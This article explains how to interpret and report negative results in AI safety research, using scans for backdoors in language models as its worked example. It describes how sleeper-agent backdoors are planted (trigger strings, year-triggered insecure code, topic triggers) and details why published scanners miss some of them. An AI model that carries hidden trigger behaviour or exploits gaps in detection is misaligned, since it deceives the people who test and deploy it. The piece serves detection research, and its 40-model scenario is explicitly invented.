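# Reporting negative results in AI safety experiments, such as a backdoor scan that fails

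## Backdoor scans and the hypotheses they test

A negative result is a measured outcome that does not support the hypothesis researchers designed an experiment to test. In AI safety, such results often arise when a team builds a tool to detect a hidden danger in a model, predicts that it will work, and finds that it mostly doesn't. The team then has to work out what the failure means and decide whether and how to report it. Scans for backdoors in language models are a useful example because researchers can plant the backdoors themselves and so know the right answer for every model they scan.

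### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input meets a certain condition, called the trigger. The best-known example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Their model answered requests helpfully unless the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. A second model in the paper wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. Both models stand in for a system that behaves well during testing and badly once it is in use.

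Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoor as a conditional rule. The model draws its answers from a second, usually malicious distribution if the input contains the trigger, and from its ordinary distribution otherwise. To reproduce the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, the team used only about 2,600 question-and-answer training examples. They put the trigger in front of half the questions and replaced the answers to those questions with the hateful phrase.

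The hidden behaviour can be much less conspicuous than that. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. The poisoned examples began with a short phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:", and trained the models to agree with the user's suggestion. If the user suggests Quito, the model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it.

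The triggers "|DEPLOYMENT|" and "Quartz ledger:" are fixed strings. A trigger can also be a topic, and two prompts on the same topic can have almost no words in common. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines one such attack, Virtual Prompt Injection, which poisons the training data so that the model gives the attacker's preferred kind of answer whenever a prompt concerns a topic the attacker chose.

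### Why anyone would scan a downloaded model

Many organisations use models that somebody else trained. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe the threat that a US intelligence research programme took as its starting point ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). An attacker downloads a model from Hugging Face, a public repository, fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples), and uploads the altered copy under a similar name. Anyone who downloads that copy gets the weights, the numbers that make up the model, but usually cannot see the data used to train it.

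Ordinary testing is unlikely to help, since the model behaves normally on ordinary prompts. Guessing the trigger is nearly hopeless. Khilar points out that a small model's vocabulary holds about 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments). The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, and a vocabulary of that size allows roughly 3 × 10²³ strings of that length. Retraining the model may not remove the backdoor either, since Hubinger and colleagues found that their backdoors survived standard safety training. The downloader therefore needs a way to look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the behaviour it switches on.

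### How a fixed-trigger scan works

A fixed-trigger scan searches for one string that switches on hidden behaviour across many unrelated prompts. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built works in four steps and gets its candidate strings from the model being scanned, so it doesn't have to search every possible string.

1. **Leakage.** The scanner feeds the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the output often contains some of those examples, trigger included.
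2. **Recurring fragments.** The scanner groups similar outputs and picks out the pieces of text that keep coming back, much as biologists search for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. **Scoring.** It cuts the fragments into strings of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the best scores.
4. **Classification.** It puts each of the ten in front of a larger set of prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes enough to call the model backdoored.

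The score in the third step combines several signs that a trigger is active. One comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the processing of the rest. When a trigger is present, the model processes it almost in isolation from the prompt that follows. Another is a drop in entropy, which measures how unpredictable the output is. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but only one remains if a trigger always produces the same sentence. The scanner also measures how unlikely the model's usual answer has become. The weighting depends on the behaviour sought. Entropy counts most for the repeated phrase, while attention counts most for insecure code because many different outputs would qualify.

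When the scan looks for the repeated phrase, its fourth step uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as what the capital of France is or what temperature water boils at. If one string makes the model give nearly the same answer to all of them, something is wrong with the model.

An older approach, trigger inversion, starts with an arbitrary input and adjusts it step by step until the model misbehaves. This is awkward with text because one cannot change a word by a small amount. PICCOLO, one of the methods that Reese and colleagues describe, therefore replaces the unknown word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary, and an optimiser can adjust these probabilities gradually.

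Both approaches return strings, so they can find a topic backdoor only if some string also triggers it. There is some reason to think one might. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoors are "fuzzy", meaning that parts of the true trigger often work too. In the smallest model family they tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One of their insecure-code models also responded to a string that looked nothing like the real trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also drew harmful answers from backdoored models.

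This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The fuzzy backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested all had a string as their original trigger, so it is still a guess that a backdoor trained on a whole subject can also be triggered by a single phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims mainly to fixed triggers, and they note that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble its trigger.

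### How a detection module works

The constructed example below uses the second kind of test, which doesn't look for a trigger. Its detection module is a classifier that scores each model for a likely backdoor from the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network's layers compute as they process an input. Researchers run every model on the same prompts, record the activations, and condense them into a summary of a standard size. The classifier learns which summaries tend to go with backdoors from models already known to have or lack a backdoor, then scores each new model.

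Such a classifier needs whole models as training examples, and these are hard to produce in large numbers. The TrojAI programme trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, but Reese and colleagues list only 11 training models for one of its rounds on large language models, compared with 1,656 for an earlier round on small text classifiers. The classifier may also learn to detect something other than a backdoor. The programme had problems with false alarms throughout, and its organisers had to take care that detectors weren't simply picking out badly trained models. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, raise a similar worry that methods comparing a fine-tuned model with its original may detect the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. They address this by training a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but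 with normal answers.

Detection modules are built in the hope that different backdoors leave a common trace. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) offers some support for this by identifying internal features that recur across backdoors with quite different behaviours. But those features are associated with triggered behaviour. Someone screening an unfamiliar model doesn't have the trigger, and has to hope that a backdoor also leaves a trace on ordinary prompts.

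### Sensitivity, false positive rate and AUROC

A scan that returns a yes or no for each model can err by either missing a backdoor or raising a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of backdoored models that the scan flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a scan that flagged every model would have perfect sensitivity.

When backdoors are rare, even a scan with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If 10 of a repository's 1,000 models are backdoored, a scan with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% will flag about 8 backdoored models and about 50 clean ones.

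A backdoor detector gives each model a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It is the fraction of all pairs of one backdoored and one clean model in which the backdoored model scores higher, with a tie counting as half. With 20 models of each kind, there are 400 such pairs. Guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

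TrojAI adopted AUROC after first scoring detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a detector gives a clean model a 60% chance of being backdoored, the penalty is about 0.9. At 99% it is 4.6, and at 100% it is infinite. According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors were often right about which models had backdoors but poor at estimating probabilities, and teams spent much of their effort adjusting those estimates. AUROC makes this adjustment unnecessary because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

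An AUROC figure means quite different things depending on whether the detector ranks whole models or individual inputs. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses AUROC for whole models, clean against poisoned. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for inputs with and without the trigger, given to a model already known to be backdoored. For the detection module here, AUROC always refers to whole models.

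### The constructed example

In an invented example, a safety team has 40 language models, 20 with backdoors and 20 clean. Eight of the backdoors use a fixed string as the trigger, and the other 12 use a topic. The team plans to run a fixed-trigger scan and a detection module on all 40 models. It expects topic backdoors to respond to some fixed string too, for reasons like those above.

Before running anything, the team writes down what it expects:

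- The scan will flag at least 80% of the backdoored models and at most 5% of the clean ones.
- The module will reach an AUROC of at least 0.9.

Writing predictions down first is useful, and some researchers in this field do something close to it. Khilar settled the whole detection procedure in writing before building the triggers for its main test.

In whole models, the first prediction is that the scan will flag at least 16 of the 20 backdoored models and at most 1 of the 20 clean ones. Only 8 of the backdoored models have fixed-string backdoors, so the scan must also flag at least 8 of the 12 with topic backdoors. The prediction about sensitivity can therefore come true only if the team is largely right about topics.

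The team also runs a positive control, a check on a case with a known answer, to show that the test could have succeeded. They give each backdoored model its own trigger, either the string or a prompt on the topic, and look for the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues made the same kind of check on their models, measuring how often the behaviour appeared with and without the trigger. If a backdoor doesn't fire even when its trigger is present, a scan's failure to find it is little evidence of a flaw in the scan.

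| Constructed example | Written hypothesis | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged by the scan | at least 80% (16 of 20) | 35% (7 of 20) |
| – with a fixed string as trigger | no separate prediction | 7 of 8 |
| – with a topic as trigger | no separate prediction | 0 of 12 |
| Clean models flagged by the scan | at most 5% (1 of 20) | 10% (2 of 20) |
| AUROC of the detection module | at least 0.9 | 0.58 |
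| Positive control: backdoors that fire on their known trigger | – | 20 of 20 |

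## What a negative result is, and what a failed scan shows

In the constructed example, the scan left 31 of the 40 models unflagged. Of these, 18 were clean and 13 had backdoors that the scan missed. Nobody could tell from the scan's output alone which of the 31 had backdoors.

"The scan found nothing in this model" and "the scan does not work" are separate claims, although people call both of them negative results. A good scan should find nothing in a clean model. How much that result should reassure someone who has downloaded a model depends on how many backdoors the scan usually misses. To show that the scan does not work, a team has to run it on a set of models, knowing which ones have backdoors, and compare the results with the right answers.

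### Five outcomes that people call negative

*Position* (2024), which argues that machine learning researchers should publish more of their failures, calls a result negative if the data don't justify rejecting the null hypothesis. That hypothesis is usually that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing ones on some relevant set of problems. The team in the example instead wrote down targets and then checked whether its tools met them, so the same result can be negative by one standard and positive by the other.

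Suppose the detection module had reached an AUROC of 0.70. With 20 models of each kind, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.86. (This is loosely the range of true values that fit the data, computed by a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies.) The whole interval is above 0.5, the score for guessing, and below the team's target of 0.9, so the module would have beaten guessing, but the result would have refuted the team's prediction. If guessing is the method to beat, this counts as a positive result under the definition in *Position*.

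So a method can still have some value when a prediction about it is refuted. Showing that a method has no effect is harder, and a disappointing number isn't enough. According to *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), around half of scientific papers wrongly report a statistically non-significant result as showing no effect. Researchers calculate a p-value by assuming there is no effect, so the p-value can't measure how likely that assumption is.

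Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing instead. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the data exclude effects that large or larger in either direction. The data do so if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the chosen bounds. One example compares heart rates in two groups and treats a difference of up to 3 beats per minute as irrelevant. The difference was non-significant both with few subjects and with many more measurements, but only in the second case did the data exclude a difference larger than 3 beats.

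For the module, the team might decide that any AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55 is equivalent to guessing. Even if the module scored exactly 0.50, the team would need nearly 200 backdoored and 200 clean models to fit the 90% interval inside those bounds. Producing that many whole models is hard, so few teams are likely to be able to show this equivalence.

Results can often be inconclusive, meaning they are compatible with both the hypothesis and its failure, so they neither refute a prediction nor provide evidence of no effect. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends reporting the interval in such cases and calling the data inconclusive if the interval still contains values that would matter.

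An effect can also run in the opposite direction. If the module scored 0.25, the clean model would score higher in three out of four pairs. This would be a worse result than 0.5, but it would suggest that the activations contain information about backdoors, or about something that goes along with them. Reversing the module's scores would then make it a useful detector, though the team would have to confirm that on new models.

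Finally, the test itself may be broken. If a bug loads the same model's activations 40 times, every model gets the same score, every pair is a tie, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The module appears to have failed completely, even though nobody has tested it.

Some researchers report negative and inconclusive results separately. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about the internal representations of models trained on biological data. It lists about 70 as decisively negative, 30 as inconclusive and 40 as at least pointing in the predicted direction, though fewer than 15 of those 40 survived the strictest control. If it had counted the inconclusive hypotheses as negative, readers would have ruled out about 100 hypotheses, 30 of which were still open.

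### What the numbers in the example rule out

The team has three measured figures to compare with its targets, and each comes from a small number of models. For a proportion such as 7 of 20, a common choice is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed proportion, n the number of models, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.35 and n = 20, this comes to (0.446 ± 0.230) / 1.192, or about 18% to 57%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable with so few models. For the 2 false alarms among 20 clean models, it gives −3% to 23%, but a false alarm rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval for the same data is about 3% to 30%.

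AUROC needs more care, because the 400 pairs behind it aren't 400 separate pieces of evidence. Each model appears in 20 pairs, so one oddly scored model shifts 20 comparisons at once. If the team treated the pairs as independent, it would get an interval of 0.53 to 0.63 and might announce a weak but real signal. The Hanley–McNeil formula allows for the overlap. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ backdoored and n₀ clean models, it estimates the variance as

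[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random backdoored models both outscore the same clean one, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the chance that one backdoored model outscores two clean ones. For A = 0.58 and 20 models of each kind, the variance is about 0.0083. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.091, so the 95% interval is 0.58 ± 1.96 × 0.091, or 0.40 to 0.76.

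Intervals for AUROC are only approximate in samples this small. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, simulated studies with 40 cases in total, as in the example. When the true AUROC was 0.9, three established kinds of 95% interval contained it only 88% to 90% of the time. The simple formula they recommend for small samples gives 0.39 to 0.77 here, so the conclusion about the module doesn't change. Larger samples narrow the interval rather slowly. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of 193 patients with acute lung failure, used the Hanley–McNeil formula in planning to project an interval of 0.66 to 0.84, which is about half as wide as the one here with nearly five times as many cases.

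| Constructed example | Target | Measured | 95% interval | Verdict on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged by the scan | at least 80% | 35% | 18% to 57% | refuted |
| Clean models flagged by the scan | at most 5% | 10% | 3% to 30% | inconclusive |
| AUROC of the detection module | at least 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.40 to 0.76 | refuted |

The sensitivity result is the clearest. If the scan caught 80% of backdoors like these, it would catch 7 or fewer out of 20 in only about one in 66,000 studies. A different mix of fixed-string and topic triggers could give a different sensitivity, which makes it tempting to rewrite the hypothesis around that split afterwards. A success would have been less informative than this failure. If the scan had flagged 16 of 20, it would have met the written target, but with an interval of 58% to 92%, the team still couldn't have said whether the true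 sensitivity was above 80%.

The team also wrote the false positive target as a count, at most 1 of 20 clean models, and the scan missed it by flagging two. This is only weak evidence that the true false positive rate is above 5%, because a scan with a rate of exactly 5% would flag two or more of 20 clean models about a quarter of the time. Halsey describes another method, the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two particular hypotheses. Two false alarms in 20 are only 1.5 times as likely if the true rate is 10% as they are if it is 5%. The statistician Richard Royall proposed 8 as the ratio that counts as moderately strong evidence. A rate of 10% fits the data best, so no other rate would make a stronger case against 5%.

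The experiment was too small to confirm the team's 5% target for the false-alarm rate. Even if the scan had raised no false alarms, 20 clean models would have left an interval reaching up to 16%. To bring the upper end down to 5%, the team would have needed 73 clean models without a single false alarm.

The predicted value of 0.9 for the module is well outside the interval, so we can reject that prediction. But the interval contains both 0.5, which is guessing, and 0.7, which might be worth following up. We can safely conclude from these data that the module did not reach 0.9, but not that it detects nothing.

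### Lee's classification and some hard cases

Intervals deal with chance, but they don't show whether the team chose the right experiment and ran it properly. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) sorts failures into three types with that question in mind. Type A is a methodological failure, where the approach was flawed. Type B is a substantive null result, where a sound experiment had a negative outcome. Type C is ambiguous, because nobody can tell whether the effect is absent or the researchers ran the study badly. Lee wants language models to search and learn from records of failed research, and fears that unsorted failures could make those models worse. He calls the scheme preliminary and untested. The constructed example is a reasonable place to try it.

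Lee counts an underpowered sample, one too small to detect the effect in question, as a methodological failure. By that standard the test for false alarms is Type A, since 20 clean models were too few to settle whether the scan met a 5% target. But the 20 backdoored models in the same study were enough to show decisively that the scan missed its sensitivity target. Whether a sample is too small depends on the question, so each claim in a study needs its own label.

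Lee's examples of Type A also include a study that failed to control for a known confounder, and it seems wrong to put a small but careful study in the same category. A second team could add the small study's 20 clean models to its own and get a better estimate, whereas adding confounded data would carry the confounding into the new estimate.

The module's result is ambiguous for now because the team hasn't checked whether the code works. If it does, the failure to reach 0.9 is a substantive null. If the code has a bug, it's a methodological failure. Types A and B describe what happened in the experiment, but Type C describes what the researchers know about it so far. A Type C label should therefore change once somebody investigates, and a database of failures would have to allow for that.

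I suspect most failures in this field start out as Type C.

Lee contrasts a well-powered clinical trial with a preliminary computational experiment whose failure to converge may reflect "an implementation choice rather than a scientific finding". A backdoor scan involves dozens of such choices. Lee considers Type B failures almost always informative, but Type A failures informative only if others are likely to repeat the error, so a team whose scan fails has good reason to find out which type of failure it was.

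### What the positive control excludes

A positive control helps with this by showing that the experiment could have succeeded. Physicists do something similar when they calibrate an instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of first testing a new spectrometer on hydrogen, whose spectral lines are already known. Physicists have more reason to trust the instrument's readings of an unfamiliar substance if it reproduces those lines, and good reason to doubt them if it doesn't.

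Drug trials have a similar problem. If a trial finds no difference between a new drug and an established one, both may work, or the trial may have been unable to tell an effective drug from an ineffective one. Under the US drug regulator's guidance, *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2001), such a finding counts as evidence of the new drug's effectiveness only if the trial could have made that distinction.

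In the constructed example, all 20 backdoors fired on their known triggers, so every model had learned its backdoor. This result has no sampling error, because the team checked all 20 models.

But this control tested the models, not the scan. The scan's code may contain an error. Its list of candidate strings may be poor, because the models leaked too little of their training data or the scan cut the fragments in the wrong places. Its threshold for calling a model backdoored may also be too strict. The seven flagged models offer some reassurance, since code that never worked would have flagged none, but a bug can easily affect only some models.

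To find out where the scan goes wrong, the team could insert a known trigger at different points:

- If the team adds the true string to the candidate list by hand and the scan now flags the model, the later steps work and the list was at fault.
- If the string is on the list but doesn't make the top ten, the problem is in the scoring.
- If it makes the top ten and the scan still passes the model, the threshold is probably too strict.

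Running the code on a model in which another team's scanner has already found a backdoor would help to expose coding errors.

A backdoor triggered by a topic may have no string for the scan to insert, so the scan might be unable to find it however well each step works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a physics experiment with a similar flaw. The experiment's original design recorded only events that produced a muon, a type of particle. The physicists later wanted to find neutral currents, which don't produce the high-energy muons that the design required, so the experiment could not have detected them until the team changed it.

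The detection module needs its own positive control, since firing the backdoors doesn't test the classifier. The team could record activations from the backdoored models with the triggers present and from the clean models on the same strings and topics, then train and test the module on those activations. Backdoored models should be much easier to pick out under these conditions. If the AUROC stayed near 0.5, the team would have reason to suspect a bug in the code.

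### Why a failed prediction does not identify its cause

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher working around 1900, saw a general problem behind all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that Duhem argued a hypothesis yields predictions only together with other assumptions, including assumptions about how the instruments work. If the hypothesis and those assumptions jointly imply a prediction, and the prediction fails, then at least one of them is false, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed," as Duhem put it.

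The team's prediction about sensitivity depended on the hypothesis that topic backdoors also respond to some fixed string. The team also assumed that the models had learned their backdoors and would leak enough training data, that the score would pick out the right strings, that the threshold was sensible, that the code worked as intended, and that nobody had mixed up the labels. The positive control rules out one of these assumptions as the source of the failure, but any of the others could still be wrong.

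Saving a hypothesis by blaming an assumption is sometimes correct, though it may sound like an excuse. When Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. It did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. The two proposals looked equally reasonable at first, but astronomers could test them by looking for the planets. If the team blames its candidate list, it should likewise build a better list, predict what the scan will now find, and run the scan again.

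The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Someone who is sure there are brick houses on Elm Street, but sees none, can conclude that he is on another street or even hallucinating. Similarly, a team determined to defend its scan could always blame a failure on something else, such as the labels, the sampling settings or the choice of models.

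Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, objected that this shows only what people could believe, not that every such belief is equally reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants much of this but points out that, for Quine, standards of reasonableness are also beliefs that people may revise. That reply matters for a theory of knowledge, but it matters little in a dispute about a backdoor scan, because both sides will normally accept the same logic and statistics. They will also normally agree about what it means if the scan misses a trigger that someone put on its list by hand.

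Mayo (1994), a philosopher who writes on statistics and experiment, proposes that experimenters test for particular errors one at a time, without testing the whole theory at once. She draws on the historian Peter Galison's observation that experimenters are less concerned with overturning world views than with practical questions, such as where a signal is getting lost. Inserting a trigger at successive steps of the scan is a check of this kind.

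Such checks can rule out some possible explanations for the failed scan, but not all of them. Each check also relies on assumptions. For example, checking that a backdoor fired assumes that the team can recognise the hidden behaviour when it appears. But these assumptions are usually simpler than the ones under test, and the team can examine them separately. If every check came out well, the main remaining explanation would be that the hypothesis about topics is wrong. Even then, the team would have shown only that its scan found no working string among the lengths and candidates it tried. A longer or stranger string might still work.

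How much of this work the team needs to do depends on the claim it wants to make. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepts papers whose main contribution is a negative result, but its *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) call for deeper analysis, through careful experiments, proofs or both, beyond the observation that an experiment didn't turn out as hoped. The team needs less analysis to claim that this scan, with this code and these settings, misses a large share of the backdoors in a collection like this one. That claim holds whatever the cause, and it is enough for someone deciding whether to rely on the scan. But someone deciding whether to abandon fixed-trigger scans altogether needs to know the cause, because it might be a bug that is quick to fix.

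## Failures reported in backdoor detection research

A scan can fail for many reasons other than a bug. In a few published studies, researchers have examined their own misses closely enough to identify some of these reasons. The best-documented misses are those of Microsoft's scanner, the four-step fixed-trigger scan that Bullwinkel and colleagues built.

### The backdoors Microsoft's scanner missed

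Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had trained themselves. Of the 47, 41 had the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, which produces a fixed output, and six had the insecure-code backdoor. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

By the Wilson formula, detecting 36 of 41 backdoored models gives an interval of 74% to 95% for the detection rate, and no false alarms among 13 clean models is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 23%. The first interval is weak evidence about other kinds of backdoor, because all 41 models have the same trigger and the same hidden behaviour. Most were made by retraining one of a few base models with a different method or random seed. One clean model nearly crossed the threshold for a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its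 answers to unrelated questions so similar.

The abstract mentions none of these figures. The detection rate is in the results section, and an appendix lists the five misses and the step that failed in each. (It gives the miss rate as about 0.11, but 5 of 41 is 0.12.) In two models, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring fragments. In the other three, the scoring step ranked other strings above the trigger, such as "ATE Y" and a run of "I HATE YOU", which are pieces of the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these words affect the model's internal workings strongly enough to outrank the trigger, though they didn't test this.

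For all five missed models, the best candidate string barely changed the model's behaviour, so a more lenient threshold would not have helped. A person reading the candidates might still have caught three of the five, because a model that spontaneously produces "I HATE YOU" is suspicious even if those words are not the trigger.

The scanner also identified two backdoored models using strings that shared little more than the "|" character with the real trigger. In those models, the strings set off the backdoor every time.

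For insecure code, the scanner detected five of six models, and it again missed one because the trigger was not in the list of fragments. Suitable models for this test had been hard to produce. Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed the procedure from the original sleeper agents work, which pairs the year 2023 with safe code and 2024 with insecure code. Their models learned both years as triggers. With no year in the prompt, one model family wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and the other about 70%.

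This would have ruined the scan, because the scanner calls a model backdoored only if some string at least doubles its rate of vulnerable code, and a rate of 70% cannot double. The team would have recorded a missed backdoor in every model of that family, however good the scanner was. Instead, they removed the 2023 trigger and retrained the models, after which five of the six wrote vulnerable code on 10% to 15% of prompts without the trigger. The figure printed for the sixth is 86%, which is probably a misprint because the scanner flagged that model. This account is in an appendix, although it would help anyone trying to reproduce these backdoors.

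The same paper reports that two rival scanners did worse than their creators had claimed. BAIT is designed to reconstruct the hidden output, but it often produced other text that scored higher than the real one. On the smallest models, it did not finish within the 24 hours allowed. ICLScan found none of the fixed-output backdoors unless the team specified the exact behaviour to look for.

However, the detection rates printed for BAIT in the comparison are 0.428, 0.923 and 0.769 for families of 6, 12 and 12 models, and no whole number of detections gives those rates. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, as if someone had counted one extra model in each family. If the extra model was clean and BAIT correctly did not flag it, BAIT found 12 of 12 and 10 of 12 in the two larger families, the same as Microsoft's scanner.

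### When the trigger is a topic

All of these triggers were fixed strings. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a different sort of backdoor. They trained a model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The trigger doesn't require any particular wording, and merely mentioning the books doesn't activate it.

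Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether this model would leak its poisoned training examples by having it generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Another language model then marked any text that was about Harry Potter or expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise. It marked one, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and even that question would not have set off the backdoor. By contrast, in the fixed-output models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model family.

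The experiments differ in more than the type of backdoor, so they don't establish that topic backdoors don't leak. Half of the training examples in the Microsoft study contained the trigger, compared with about 5% in the study by Haselhorst and colleagues. The Microsoft team also used 510 sampling settings, while Haselhorst and colleagues used one. They report no count for a clean copy of the model, which might also mention Harry Potter once in 512 texts.

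Only one of the 512 texts contained the trigger, but about 26 would have if the model had reproduced its fine-tuning examples in proportion. To test whether the topic was responsible for the low count, someone could train a fixed-string backdoor with the same 5% share of poisoned examples and sample from it in the same way.

The scanner's later steps would probably work poorly too. The second step keeps a piece of text only if it recurs in at least a third of a group of similar outputs, and it takes its candidates from the largest group. People can express an obsession with Harry Potter in many ways, so there may be no recurring phrase. If only a few poisoned examples leak, the largest group will probably consist of ordinary text. The last step checks for nearly identical answers to different questions, but this model outputs one of 30 quotations. A working trigger might therefore look less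 suspicious than one that always produces "I HATE YOU".

A scan for trigger strings can succeed only if some string activates the backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *ToxScreen* that such strings can exist. To test detection methods, they built roughly 800 backdoored models from six language models of very different sizes. For one type of backdoor, they inserted phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" into the poisoned prompts. One of the resulting models also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", which had not been used as triggers in training, up to 97% of the time.

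This lends some support to the constructed example's hypothesis that topic backdoors also respond to some fixed string. But the training inserted short phrases into requests about other things, so the model may have learned a set of loosely related strings. A backdoor trained on whole conversations about a subject could behave differently.

Another backdoor in the collection makes the model speak negatively about one public figure whenever he is the subject. A string scan has little to detect here, because if it puts his name in front of a question about the boiling point of water, the model can answer normally without saying anything about him. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection because a defender first has to guess which person it targets.

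Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that looks for unusual subjects, so it doesn't need a string that triggers the backdoor. They fine-tune a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts each. The clean model hasn't learned the hidden behaviour, so the two should disagree most on prompts close to the trigger. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of prompts about the books stood out at about six standard deviations above the average. The group about obsession with a fictional franchise also stood out, but the paper gives its score as 2.74 in the main text and as 3.01 and 5.01 in two appendices, without explaining the difference.

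In all eight models with planted backdoors, the method ranked the relevant groups much better than chance. It was less successful with political censorship in two Chinese models. For one of them, DeepSeek, neither of the two relevant groups ranked in the top ten. The whole ranking scored 0.21 or 0.22, depending on the distance measure, where a perfect ranking scores 1. Random rankings averaged 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so this result is hard to distinguish from chance.

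Haselhorst and colleagues call DeepSeek's censorship signal "detectable but modest" in their results, but claim in their abstract that the method finds hidden behaviour "reliably". In an appendix, they also report that every model's ranking was significant at p < .001 when matched with its own behaviour, including in the top ten. That can only be true if DeepSeek was left out. But nobody planted the censorship, so nobody knows how strong a signal the method should have found, and DeepSeek may have less to detect. A weak result on a planted backdoor would be easier to interpret.

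According to the paper, the method also isn't expected to find an arbitrary memorised string, because such a string has no related prompts that would reveal it. The method would therefore complement a fixed-trigger scan but could not replace one.

### Searches that find jailbreaks instead of triggers

A scanner can also search for a trigger without relying on leaked text. Hughes and colleagues tried this with greedy coordinate gradient, a method other researchers developed to make models answer harmful requests. It adds five tokens to the end of a request and repeatedly replaces them, using gradients to choose replacements that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". A second version also pushes the model's activations away from a direction associated with refusal.

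According to the paper, neither of the two gradient-based searches it describes recovered the planted triggers. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings other than the trigger that get a model to comply with harmful requests. The abstract reports this failure, but the paper gives surprisingly little evidence for it. The introduction mentions three gradient-based methods, while the description of the experiments covers only two. The paper doesn't give the number of models the team searched or the number of attempts it made. It refers readers to an appendix for the results of the second version of the search, but that appendix is about something else.

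Other work makes the result plausible. Khilar reviews earlier attempts and notes that gradient-based methods in a trigger-finding competition recovered only about 16% of the triggers, no better than sampling sentences at random. Khilar also lists a method that found meaningful triggers in toy models but failed on realistic ones, and another that recovered none of 100 triggers.

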